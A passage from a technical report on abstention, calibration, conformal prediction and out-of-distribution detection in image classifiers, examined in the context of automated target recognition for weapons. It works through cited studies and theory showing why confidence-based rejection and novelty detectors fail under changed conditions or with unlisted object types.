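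A classifier cannot correctly identify an object whose type is missing from its list. Every answer it gives about such an object is wrong, so a monitor that looks for likely errors has to flag all of these objects, just as a detector of unfamiliar inputs does. Abstaining when an error is likely therefore has its main advantage when familiar types of object appear under changed conditions, because some answers are still correct and need not be rejected.

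*AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*, an article in Mobility Engineering Technology, describes work by the US Army Research Laboratory and university partners on networks that are confident only when they are right. One application is aided target recognition. The article gives no test results.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who had earlier studied machines for reading characters, published the standard rule for abstaining in 1970. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $c$. If the most probable type has probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. Answering is therefore no worse than abstaining when

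$$p \ge 1 - c$$

If abstaining is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, the system should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying this rule does not require the exact probability. If abstaining is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is 80%. The system should then answer for an image at 88% and another at 96%, and it is enough to establish that both exceed 80%. Full calibration requires more than this, which helps explain why abstention looks feasible to its advocates.

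Abstention works only if the system's confidence falls on the correct side of the threshold. Consider a system that reports 90% confidence but is right 25% of the time, as the Air Force program reportedly was. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for abstaining, the system calculates an expected penalty of 0.10 for answering, which is no worse than abstaining, so it answers. The actual expected penalty for answering is 0.75. A threshold of 95% would have made this system abstain, but not one that reported 97% confidence with the same accuracy.

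*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that the true probabilities are difficult to estimate, especially with deep networks. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class can do better. Developers of a weapon could then require more confidence for a type that the classifier often confuses with civilian vehicles. But they would have to choose the thresholds using images they already have, so the thresholds might not suit new conditions.

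The simple form of the rule also penalizes every wrong answer equally. Labelling a BMP-2 as a T-72 may matter little if both are lawful targets, but labelling a bus as a T-72 could kill its passengers. If developers set the penalty for any error at 1,000 times the penalty for abstaining, the threshold rises to 99.9%, and the system then depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate near 100%.

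### Coverage and error

A selective classifier is one that may abstain. It combines an ordinary classifier with a score and answers only when the score reaches a threshold. Its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, lowers the error rate among the answers.

The two imaginary classifiers from the discussion of calibration, with 1,000 images each, show the trade-off. The last column of this table gives the lowest error the overconfident classifier could have at the same coverage if its score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

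| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Error among answers, calibrated | Error among answers, overconfident | Overconfident, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 16.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 10.6% | 30.6% | 19.4% |
| 95% | 50% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 0% |

Abstention helps both classifiers, but the overconfident one still performs poorly. With an abstention penalty of 0.1, Chow's rule allows answers only in the bottom row. The calibrated classifier then makes 25 errors and abstains 500 times, for a total penalty of 75. The overconfident one makes 125 errors, for a total of 175, which is more than the 100 it would get by abstaining on everything.

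*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the gap between the last two columns to ambiguous images, networks too weak for the task, poor ranking of images by confidence, small test sets, and other causes, including imperfect training and changed conditions. Recalibration does little to improve the ranking. If a correction lowers every confidence percentage but keeps the images in the same order, the most confident half contains the same images as before. Temperature scaling can reorder some images, but in tests on photographs of 100 object types it improved calibration and left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

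Recalibration can still change when a system with a fixed threshold abstains. In the earlier three-type example, temperature scaling lowered the confidence in "T-72" from above 90% to well below it, so a system with a 90% threshold would answer before the correction and abstain after it. So developers need good calibration to set the threshold correctly, and a good ranking of answers by confidence to avoid discarding correct answers along with wrong ones.

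Testers can also choose a threshold by counting errors. *ShiftGuard* (2026) credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with an algorithm that picks a threshold with a guaranteed upper bound on the error rate among the system's answers. The bound comes from a binomial confidence interval. For example, if a system answers 299 test images at a threshold fixed beforehand and gets all of them right, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. To show a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 answers without an error. Both conclusions hold only for images from the same population as the test images.

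### Estimating uncertainty

Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities from a single network, while an ensemble combines several networks trained separately on the same task. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a typical ensemble of five networks with the same design, which differ only in the random numbers used in training. Each network gives probabilities for a new image. The system averages them to get its answer and measures uncertainty by how much they vary between networks.

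Bayesian methods give a theoretical reason for averaging. Many different settings of a network's weights, $\theta$, fit the training data $D$ about equally well. A Bayesian classifier averages over all of them in proportion to how plausible each is in light of the data:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m)$$

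Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so engineers average over a sample of $M$ networks. An ensemble is one such sample. Monte Carlo dropout takes less training because it needs only one trained network. The system runs the same image through that network several times, randomly switching off some units on each pass, and treats each pass as a different network. With either method, the weapon has to do several times as much computation for every image as it would with a single pass through one network.

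The sample makes it possible to separate two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty due to ambiguous data (aleatoric uncertainty) arises when the image itself does not settle the answer. Uncertainty due to limited data (epistemic uncertainty) arises when the training images do not settle which network is right, and more training data generally reduces it. Researchers commonly measure both with entropy, which is zero when one type has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly:

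$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities. The networks' average entropy is the part due to ambiguous data, and the difference between the two measures how much the networks disagree. In this invented example, three networks classify three vehicles. Each entry lists the probabilities of T-72, BMP-2 and BTR-70, in percent.

| | Vehicle almost hidden by trees | Unlisted vehicle, networks disagree | Unlisted vehicle, networks agree |
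|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 33 / 33 / 33 | 90 / 5 / 5 | 90 / 5 / 5 |
| Network B | 33 / 33 / 33 | 5 / 90 / 5 | 90 / 5 / 5 |
| Network C | 33 / 33 / 33 | 5 / 5 / 90 | 90 / 5 / 5 |
| Average | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 90 / 5 / 5 |
| Total uncertainty (bits) | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.57 |
| Due to ambiguous data | 1.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Due to limited data | 0 | 1.02 | 0 |

The hidden vehicle and the first unlisted one have the same average probabilities, so a system with a 90% threshold abstains on both. An advocate of abstention can fairly say that the reason for abstaining doesn't matter. For the unlisted vehicle, each network alone would have given an answer at 90%, so the ensemble has prevented an error. It doesn't prevent the error in the last column, because all three networks make the same mistake. The system reports "T-72" at 90%, with no disagreement to suggest a problem.

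Networks trained on the same images can easily make the same mistake. If a T-62 has the features that three such networks associate with a T-72, all three can misidentify it, even though their training began from different random starting points. Adding more images of listed vehicles may make the networks agree more closely without training any of them to recognize a T-62.

### Tests under changed conditions

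Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared these methods on small photographs of ten object types. BatchEnsemble imitates an ensemble with fewer computing resources by making small adjustments to one shared set of weights. The researchers tested each method on clean photographs and on the same photographs with the strongest level of artificial corruption, and measured how often it accepted pictures of house numbers as familiar.

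| Method | Accuracy, clean | Calibration error, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted | False acceptance, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 3.4 points | 55.8% | 32.3 points | 31.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 2.1 points | 57.8% | 25.1 points | 32.4% |
| Separately trained ensemble | 95.2% | 0.7 points | 57.5% | 20.6 points | 19.9% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 3.2 points | 54.7% | 30.8 points | 29.7% |

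The separately trained ensemble had the lowest calibration error on both clean and corrupted photographs, and the fewest false acceptances. Disagreement among its members rose, as it should, to almost five times the clean level on corrupted photographs and more than seven times on house numbers. But its calibration error was about 30 times as large on corrupted photographs as on clean ones, so a developer who saw only the clean result would have greatly overestimated its reliability. BatchEnsemble hardly improved on the single network because its members were nearly identical. This is a problem for weapons whose onboard computers cannot run several full networks, although BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

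The satellite and aerial tests by Lehmann and colleagues bear more directly on abstention. Besides temperature scaling, which failed under cloud, they tried ensembles of five final layers on top of one shared network. These reduced calibration error somewhat under medium cloud, but for one model they increased it under the heaviest cloud. Because the members shared most of their weights, this was a weaker test of ensembling than one with separate networks. A Bayesian final layer called a Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, but it raised calibration error on clean images from 3.6 to 10.8 points.

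Lehmann and colleagues then let each model abstain on the 10% of images about which it was least confident. As the images got worse, the gain in accuracy shrank to zero, and for a few models abstaining made accuracy slightly worse. That test is harsh, because average accuracy under the heaviest cloud was only 15%, and dropping a tenth of the images would have raised it to just 16.7% even with a perfect ranking. Their other measure is the gap between the error rate among answers and the error rate that a perfect ranking would give, averaged over all levels of coverage. The gap grew from 3.8 points on clean images to 18.7 under medium cloud and 20.1 under the heaviest, which means confidence had become a much poorer guide to which answers to withhold.

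In the same study, an average of 9.9% of all test images across the models and types of corruption had features unusually far from those of their clean versions, yet received a wrong label with over 90% confidence. A system using Chow's rule with a 90% threshold would have labelled all of them instead of abstaining. The share of such images was 14% for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar pattern with corrupted photographs and with medical images from a different hospital. Selective classifiers fell further short of a perfect ranking as conditions moved further from those in training.

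Disagreement within an ensemble may be least useful when conditions change only a little. *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks* (2025) compared the disagreement among five networks with the size of their errors on a numerical estimation task. The correlation was 0.83 under a strong shift but only about 0.04 under moderate and mild ones, apparently because the networks had converged on nearly the same solution. Monte Carlo dropout was steadier, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. These results may not carry over to images, but a weapon would often encounter moderate shifts, such as a change in viewing angle.

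A network can even be less uncertain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a network's weights and measured how much its answers changed. The answers changed more for known classes than for inputs far from the training data, so their method treats low uncertainty as a sign of novelty. A system that abstains when uncertainty is high, as is usual, would have abstained on the known classes before the unfamiliar inputs. Low uncertainty was also a weaker sign of novelty when new classes resembled known ones.

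A model's confidence does not always fall as it should when it has less information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos and found that its confidence changed only modestly when it received a third of the frames. A weapon that sees a vehicle only briefly would need a much clearer drop in confidence.

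These tests mostly use confidence or disagreement to predict errors. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, used a network's internal features instead. The network locates runways in images taken from a landing aircraft. The error monitor records the range of feature values from correct detections in training and rejects any detection whose values fall outside that range. They compared it with a novelty monitor that checks only four simple properties of the image, including brightness and colour saturation. All figures below are shares of all test images.

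| Test images | Wrong, no monitor | Wrong and accepted, error monitor | Correct but rejected, error monitor | Wrong and accepted, novelty monitor | Correct but rejected, novelty monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Heaviest fog | 29.3% | 21.3% | 9.0% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Heaviest noise | 81.6% | 76.9% | 8.5% | 0% | 18.4% |

On ordinary images, the results favour abstaining when an error is likely. The error monitor caught about as many errors as the novelty monitor while rejecting fewer than half as many correct detections. Under heavy noise, the error monitor missed nearly all the errors, probably because the noise disturbed both the detections and the features the monitor relied on. The novelty monitor missed none because it rejected every image. In fog, the novelty monitor rejected two-thirds of all images even though the network had been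 right about them.

Dario and colleagues conclude that developers should combine monitors. Three monitors together, including one that checked the aircraft's position and attitude, cut the errors on ordinary images roughly in half, to 10.5% of all images, but also rejected correct outputs on another 31.1%. The group considers that rate of false rejection too high for safety-critical use. Its results also weaken the claim that a system can do without detecting novelty, since the novelty monitor caught most of the errors under noise and heavy fog.

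*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) makes a related proposal, which is to discard a prediction, however confident, when the internal features that the network's last stage normally relies on are absent. This could catch a confident answer based on noise. It is less likely to catch a T-62 tank mislabelled as a T-72, because most of the expected features would be present.

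### Conformal prediction

In conformal prediction, the system outputs a set of types instead of one. The method provides a guarantee on how often the set contains the correct type, and it doesn't require accurate probabilities. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method and then extends it.

Suppose developers have 99 labelled images that they did not use in training. For each, they compute a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct type, so a high score means that the classifier did badly. With $n$ images and an error level of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score at position

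$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.95 \rceil = 95$$

counting up from the smallest. Suppose the 95th smallest score is 0.80. For a new image, the system then lists every type with a score of at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 20%. An image with 70% for the T-72, 25% for the BMP-2 and 5% for the BTR-70 gives a set of two types, the T-72 and the BMP-2. The earlier image with 92.6% for the T-72 gives a set of one. Developers could program a weapon to abstain whenever the set contains more than one type.

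The guarantee follows from counting. Adding the new image's score for its correct type to the 99 others gives 100 scores. If nothing distinguishes the new image from the rest, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The set leaves out the correct type only if that score is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. This holds even for a badly overconfident classifier, because the method sets the cut-off using the scores that the classifier produced.

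However, the 95% guarantee is an average over all images and does not apply separately to those on which the weapon would act. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain a single type, and all 50 sets without the correct type are among them. The overall guarantee holds, but 12.5% of the single-type answers are wrong. Xie and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee the same level for every kind of image without stronger assumptions or unlimited data.

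The counting argument also needs exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration images and the new image is equally probable. Independent images from one population satisfy this. The condition fails if the calibration images were taken from an oblique angle and the new one from overhead, because scores at the new angle will tend to be higher. Suppose the classifier gives 90% to one type in every overhead image and is right 25% of the time. No other type can have more than 10%, so with the same cut-off every set contains a single type and the weapon never abstains, although 75% of the sets omit the true type and the nominal error level is 5%. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, notes more generally that learning theory provides statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If a system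 mostly meets conditions that its data cover poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

### What reweighting can repair

Changed conditions need not void the guarantee if developers know how the conditions have changed. They can give each calibration image a weight equal to its frequency in the new conditions divided by its frequency in the calibration data:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)}$$

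Suppose 90% of calibration images are oblique and 10% steep, while half of the images in an operation will be steep. Each steep image gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each oblique one gets 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Developers then choose the cut-off from the weighted scores. With about 100 calibration images, ten steep ones carry half the total weight, so the cut-off depends heavily on very few images.

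Reweighting assumes that only the mix of images has changed, and it requires developers to know the new mix. According to *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, such methods typically need some data, usually unlabeled, from the new conditions in advance. A delivery company can fly trial runs in a new country, but an armed force may have no comparable images of the territory it is about to attack. If the calibration data contain no steep images at all, reweighting cannot help because there are no scores from such images to give more weight to.

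Reweighting cannot handle a new object type. If the object is a bus and the list contains only three military vehicles, every possible set is wrong, including the set of all three. Xie and colleagues prove that when the probability of a new type is greater than the chosen error level, the share of sets containing the correct type cannot exceed 1 minus that probability. If 20% of the objects a weapon encounters are unlisted, at most 80% of its sets can be right, whatever guarantee level the developers chose.

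Their remedy is an extra label, the "joker", which stands for any type not seen before. A statistical test determines when to include it, and the guarantee then holds again even when new types appear. The test is related to the Good–Turing estimator, which ecologists use to infer the chance of finding a new species from the number of species observed exactly once. This inference makes sense for a random sample from nature. But a military training collection with hundreds of images of each of ten chosen vehicles has no type that appears only once, so the estimate would be zero however many unlisted vehicles were on the battlefield. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that new types must appear in operations at the rate the calibration data suggest.

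## The case that a classifier cannot know what it has not learned

Detectors and abstention rules work only if an unlisted object changes something they can measure, such as the network's features, its confidence or the agreement among several networks. Li and colleagues, from New York University and the bank Capital One, argue that developers have no general reason to expect such a change. They consider it a mistake to use a network trained only on familiar types to detect unfamiliar ones, and they don't think a better score or a larger model will solve the problem.

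Li and colleagues argue that training rewards a network for learning features that separate the classes it is trained on. A network learning to tell trucks from cars needs features that differ between the two, but it doesn't need features that differ between trucks and dogs, because no training image shows a dog. If a dog shares the features that the network uses to recognise trucks, the network may label it a truck with high confidence, even though a network trained on both dogs and trucks would easily tell them apart.

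Suppose a classifier for the T-72, the BMP-2 and the BTR-70 can sort all its training images by gun length and by whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks. A tracked howitzer with a long gun will then have the features of a T-72, because training did not require the network to learn more about the hull or turret. Its Mahalanobis distance will be low, since that measures how unusual an image's features are. The classifier's stated confidence in the T-72 will be high, since that measures how clearly one listed type beats the others. Neither measures whether the object belongs to any listed type.

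### Tests on photographs

Li and colleagues trained a small network to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar types with an AUROC of 53.7%, hardly better than chance. Another small network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Training on so few types favours the argument, because a network can separate two or three types using few features.

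The group also tested 14 larger networks on the 1,000 object types of ImageNet. The unfamiliar images came from ImageNet-OOD (other object types from a bigger version of ImageNet), Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (wild species). The false acceptance rate averaged 66.5% with stated confidence as the score. It also averaged over 60% with three other scores based on the classifier's outputs, including the energy score.

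These averages don't show that results improved with scale. The table compares ResNet-18, a small older network, with ViT-G/14, the largest one tested, which had learned general features from internet-scale data. The "highest type score" is the top score before the softmax step.

| Score and unfamiliar images | False acceptance, ResNet-18 | False acceptance, ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ImageNet-OOD | 83% | 56% |
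| Highest type score, ImageNet-OOD | 85% | 45% |
| Stated confidence, Textures | 71% | 48% |
| Highest type score, Textures | 57% | 34% |

Pretraining may help partly because the model has already seen the types that were meant to be unfamiliar. In a wider comparison of 54 models, Li and colleagues found a jump in detection on ImageNet-OOD among those pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet. A pretrained military classifier could benefit in the same way on common vehicles, but probably not on rare ones. Large networks have not removed the problem either. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tested supervised set-ups on a newer set of unlisted photographs and found that every one accepted most of them.

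### Missing features and irrelevant ones

A detector can fail because the network never computed a useful feature, or because the feature exists but the detector gives it too little weight. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the network's features for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Developers can't train a real detector this way because they don't have images of everything the system will meet. Li and colleagues treat the oracle's error, 100% minus its AUROC, as the lowest error that any score based on those features can achieve. On ImageNet-OOD, that error was still over 5% with ViT-G/14.

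They call this error "irreducible", which is too strong, because the oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the features and a curved one might separate the images better. An AUROC of nearly 95% also means that the largest network had computed most of what a detector would need. But the best of the six ordinary scores they tried did consistently worse than the oracle, and much of that gap came from irrelevant features.

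Irrelevant features make a detector based on Mahalanobis distance less sensitive. In the earlier example with two features, image B was 4 standard deviations from the T-72 average in one feature, and the detector flagged it. Now suppose the network computes 512 independent features and an unlisted vehicle is unusual in only one of them, again by 4 standard deviations. The squared distance of a familiar image is a sum of 512 small random contributions. It averages 512, and 95% of familiar images fall below about 566. The squared distance of the unlisted vehicle averages 527, so a detector with its threshold at 566 flags only about 11% of such vehicles, compared with 5% of familiar ones.

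Discarding the other 511 features would solve this, but developers would have to know which one to keep. Li and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the features vary most, and kept the number of directions that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average across four networks. However, the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Developers who chose features to detect civilian buses might therefore make the detector worse at detecting an unfamiliar armoured vehicle.

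### Training on one kind of imagery

A classifier trained on one kind of imagery can fail to recognize very different inputs as unfamiliar, as well as the near types that seem, from the argument so far, to be the main danger. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure with collections that included satellite images and microscope slides. Target classifiers also often learn from a single type of sensor.

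If every training image is a radar image, the features that mark an image as radar do not help the network tell a T-72 from a BMP-2, so training gives it no reason to preserve them. Training instead concentrates the variation among images in the few directions that separate the listed types (at most two directions for three types). If the features of a completely different image also vary little outside those directions, neither distance nor confidence can reliably distinguish it. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) proves that the network loses all the information that marks an image as radar, but only under the idealised assumption that training keeps nothing except what it needs for the labels.

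Yang and colleagues found that in six of their eight collections, the number of directions the features effectively used was close to the number of types. Some signal survived, because unfamiliar images usually varied more outside those directions than familiar ones did. They then trained networks to preserve some of the general features of DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. Averaged over the collections, this lowered the rate of wrongly accepted images from other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points for three distance-based scores.

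DINOv2 on its own accepted only 1.09% of images from other domains, but 81.21% of images of new types from the same domain. A general-purpose model may therefore easily detect that a photograph is not a radar image, but still accept an image of a new type of vehicle from the same radar.

### Objections to the usual remedies

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to have low confidence on a collection of other images, improved detection of most new object types in Li and colleagues' tests. It did not help with handwritten digits, which differ greatly from the photographs used as outliers, although the classifier in the AFRL radar study did detect digits after outlier exposure. More seriously for weapons, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on known types under changed conditions by over 10%. A classifier trained this way may also give low confidence to a T-72 seen from a new angle, even when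 it could still have identified the tank correctly.

Adding an "anything else" class at least trains the network on the right distinction, but, as described earlier, the examples in that class must resemble what the system will encounter. Li and colleagues also tried combining a feature score with the network's confidence, which helped on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two collections. The combination cannot help when an object has ordinary features and one label scores well above the rest.

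Their objection to Bayesian methods is that the uncertainty due to limited data shrinks as familiar data grow, even for objects that appear nowhere in the data. Suppose a two-type classifier gives an unlisted object a score gap of $m$ on average, and that the gap has a standard deviation of $s$ across plausible networks. A standard approximation for the averaged probability is

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}}$$

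If the average gap is 5 and $s$ is 10 after training on 100 images, the averaged probability is 69%. In simple models $s$ falls with the square root of the number of images, so 10,000 images would reduce $s$ to 1 and raise the probability to 98.6%. The object is as unfamiliar as before, but a system with a 90% threshold would now identify it instead of abstaining.

Li and colleagues observed this with a Bayesian final layer that sorted aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the layer got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network. The objection has less force for a classifier trained on only 25 images per type, because it still has plenty of uncertainty to measure. But an armed force that collects more images of its listed targets to improve accuracy could also make the classifier's uncertainty a weaker warning of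 unfamiliar inputs.

### Why modelling familiar data is not enough

Another approach is to train a generative model, which estimates how probable each input is among familiar data, and to flag the improbable ones. By Bayes' rule, however, the chance that an input $x$ is unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid\text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid\text{familiar})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar})}{P(\text{familiar})}$$

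A model of familiar data supplies only $p(x\mid\text{familiar})$. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an example that uses a single measurement. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred on 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, but a model centred far below 0 detects the unfamiliar values better, despite fitting the familiar data very badly. It does so because it treats every higher value as less familiar, which is the right rule in this case. The AUROCs below are calculated from the bell curves, and the last column shows what happens if the unfamiliar values lie on the other side of 0.

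| Model of familiar data | Unfamiliar values centred on 2 | Unfamiliar values centred on −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0 (correct) | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Centred far below 0 | 92.1% | 7.9% |

No score can do better than 92.1% in either case, and reaching that figure requires knowing which side the unfamiliar values lie on. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik agree that probability under a model of familiar data can fail, but defend the ratio as a principled method. Li and colleagues accept the ratio as the right quantity. It is hard to use in practice because the developer must supply a model of the unfamiliar objects, or at least a reasonable stand-in.

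Results with real images are similarly uneven. A diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) trained on ImageNet did very badly at detecting images from the Textures dataset, but fairly well with those from iNaturalist. The sea-surface detector described earlier, which also models only familiar data, did well at a task that did not require it to tell similar objects apart.

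### Confidence far from the training data

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs also has a geometric cause, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out for a common family of networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network built from such units divides the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the score of type $k$ is a linear function of the pixel values plus a constant:

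$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

Take any image $x$ and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number $\alpha$. The image then moves along a ray, a straight line leading away from zero. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. As there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there for good. From that point on, the gap between the scores of types $i$ and $j$ is

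$$z_i(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_i - v_j)\cdot x + (a_i - a_j)$$

The last bracket is constant, so for the winning type the gap grows steadily with $\alpha$. With two types, softmax turns a gap of $g$ into a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-g})$:

| Score gap | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Confidence therefore approaches 100% as the input moves outward along almost any ray, even though the input resembles the training data less and less. The proof assumes that no two types have identical weights $v_k$ in the same region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Temperature scaling does not prevent this. If the scores are divided by 2, the gap between them must be twice as large to give the same confidence, and the ray reaches that gap further out. Raising the confidence threshold for abstention fails for the same reason.

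Real sensor values, however, have a maximum, so the ray leaves the set of possible images long before infinity. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images. To test valid images, they brightened random noise until ordinary networks gave it 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. On four datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received over 95% confidence. Confident errors on strange inputs are therefore possible within the valid range, but these inputs are artificial. Many would contain large areas at maximum brightness, which a simple check could catch.

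Developers can also repair much of this fault. Hein and colleagues trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The share of confident answers in the brightened-noise test fell to 3.4% or less on three of the datasets and to 50.2% on the fourth. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed class can keep confidence in the listed types from growing without limit.

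Noise training did much less for unfamiliar types that resemble the ones a classifier has learned. In a network trained on ten kinds of object, it cut the false acceptance rate for house numbers from 78% to 12%, but the rate for photographs of 100 other kinds of object barely moved, from 71.5% to 71.1%. Geometry explains why a classifier can be confident about noise, but it accepts a T-62 because the T-62 has the features of a T-72.

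### Limits on what any method can guarantee

All these results concern particular scores and networks, so a better method might in principle escape them. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), asked what any learning method could guarantee if it received only familiar examples. They call detection learnable if the expected error of the learned rule approaches the lowest possible error as the number of examples, $n$, grows:

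$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[R_D(A(S))\big] - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h) \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n)\to 0$$

Here $S$ is the sample of familiar data, $A(S)$ is the rule learned from it, $R_D$ is the error on a mix $D$ of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of rules the method can choose from. A single bound $\varepsilon(n)$ must hold for every mix under consideration.

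Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if every possible mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed, except in the trivial case where all the available rules flag the same inputs. The main reason is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose that 40% of T-72 images and 40% of T-62 images are so poor that they could equally well show either tank, and that the detector was trained only on T-72s. Passing all the ambiguous images wrongly accepts 40% of the T-62s, while flagging them all wrongly rejects 40% of the T-72s. If one vehicle in ten is a T-62, passing them causes errors on 4% of all vehicles and flagging them causes errors on 36%. If nine in ten are T-62s, the figures are reversed. The training images are the same in both cases, so the detector cannot learn from them which rule is better.

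Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. The second proof shows this under three assumptions about the available rules. First, for any input, at least one rule would flag it as unfamiliar. Second, there is no upper limit on how many distinct inputs a rule can accept as familiar. Third, the rules have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of flexibility defined as the largest number of inputs they can divide into familiar and unfamiliar in every possible way. This dimension is generally finite for ordinary neural networks. The difficulty arises because any finite sample leaves gaps between the familiar examples and does not show whether familiar or unfamiliar objects occupy them.

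For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but this helps little in practice, because an image of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take more than $10^{39{,}000}$ forms. Without further assumptions, a learner might have to see nearly every form a familiar object can take.

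*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the group's paper, shows that the limits also apply to AUROC. Both papers identify cases where detection is learnable, including images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both object type and style. The group concludes that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that developers need different methods for different settings.

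Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the theory had become more pessimistic than practice warrants. They relax the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may depend on the data. Under this definition, detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from every familiar one, though a mere absence of overlap is not enough. With that gap, their general procedure amounts to accepting an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer with more examples.

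This closely resembles the nearest-neighbour detector from earlier in the report, and helps explain why that detector can work. But the guarantee requires developers to know $\tau$. They can measure distances among familiar images, but they may not have the images needed to measure the gap between a T-72 and the nearest unlisted vehicle. If the network gives a T-62 the same features as a T-72, the gap between them is zero.

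### Known unknowns in war

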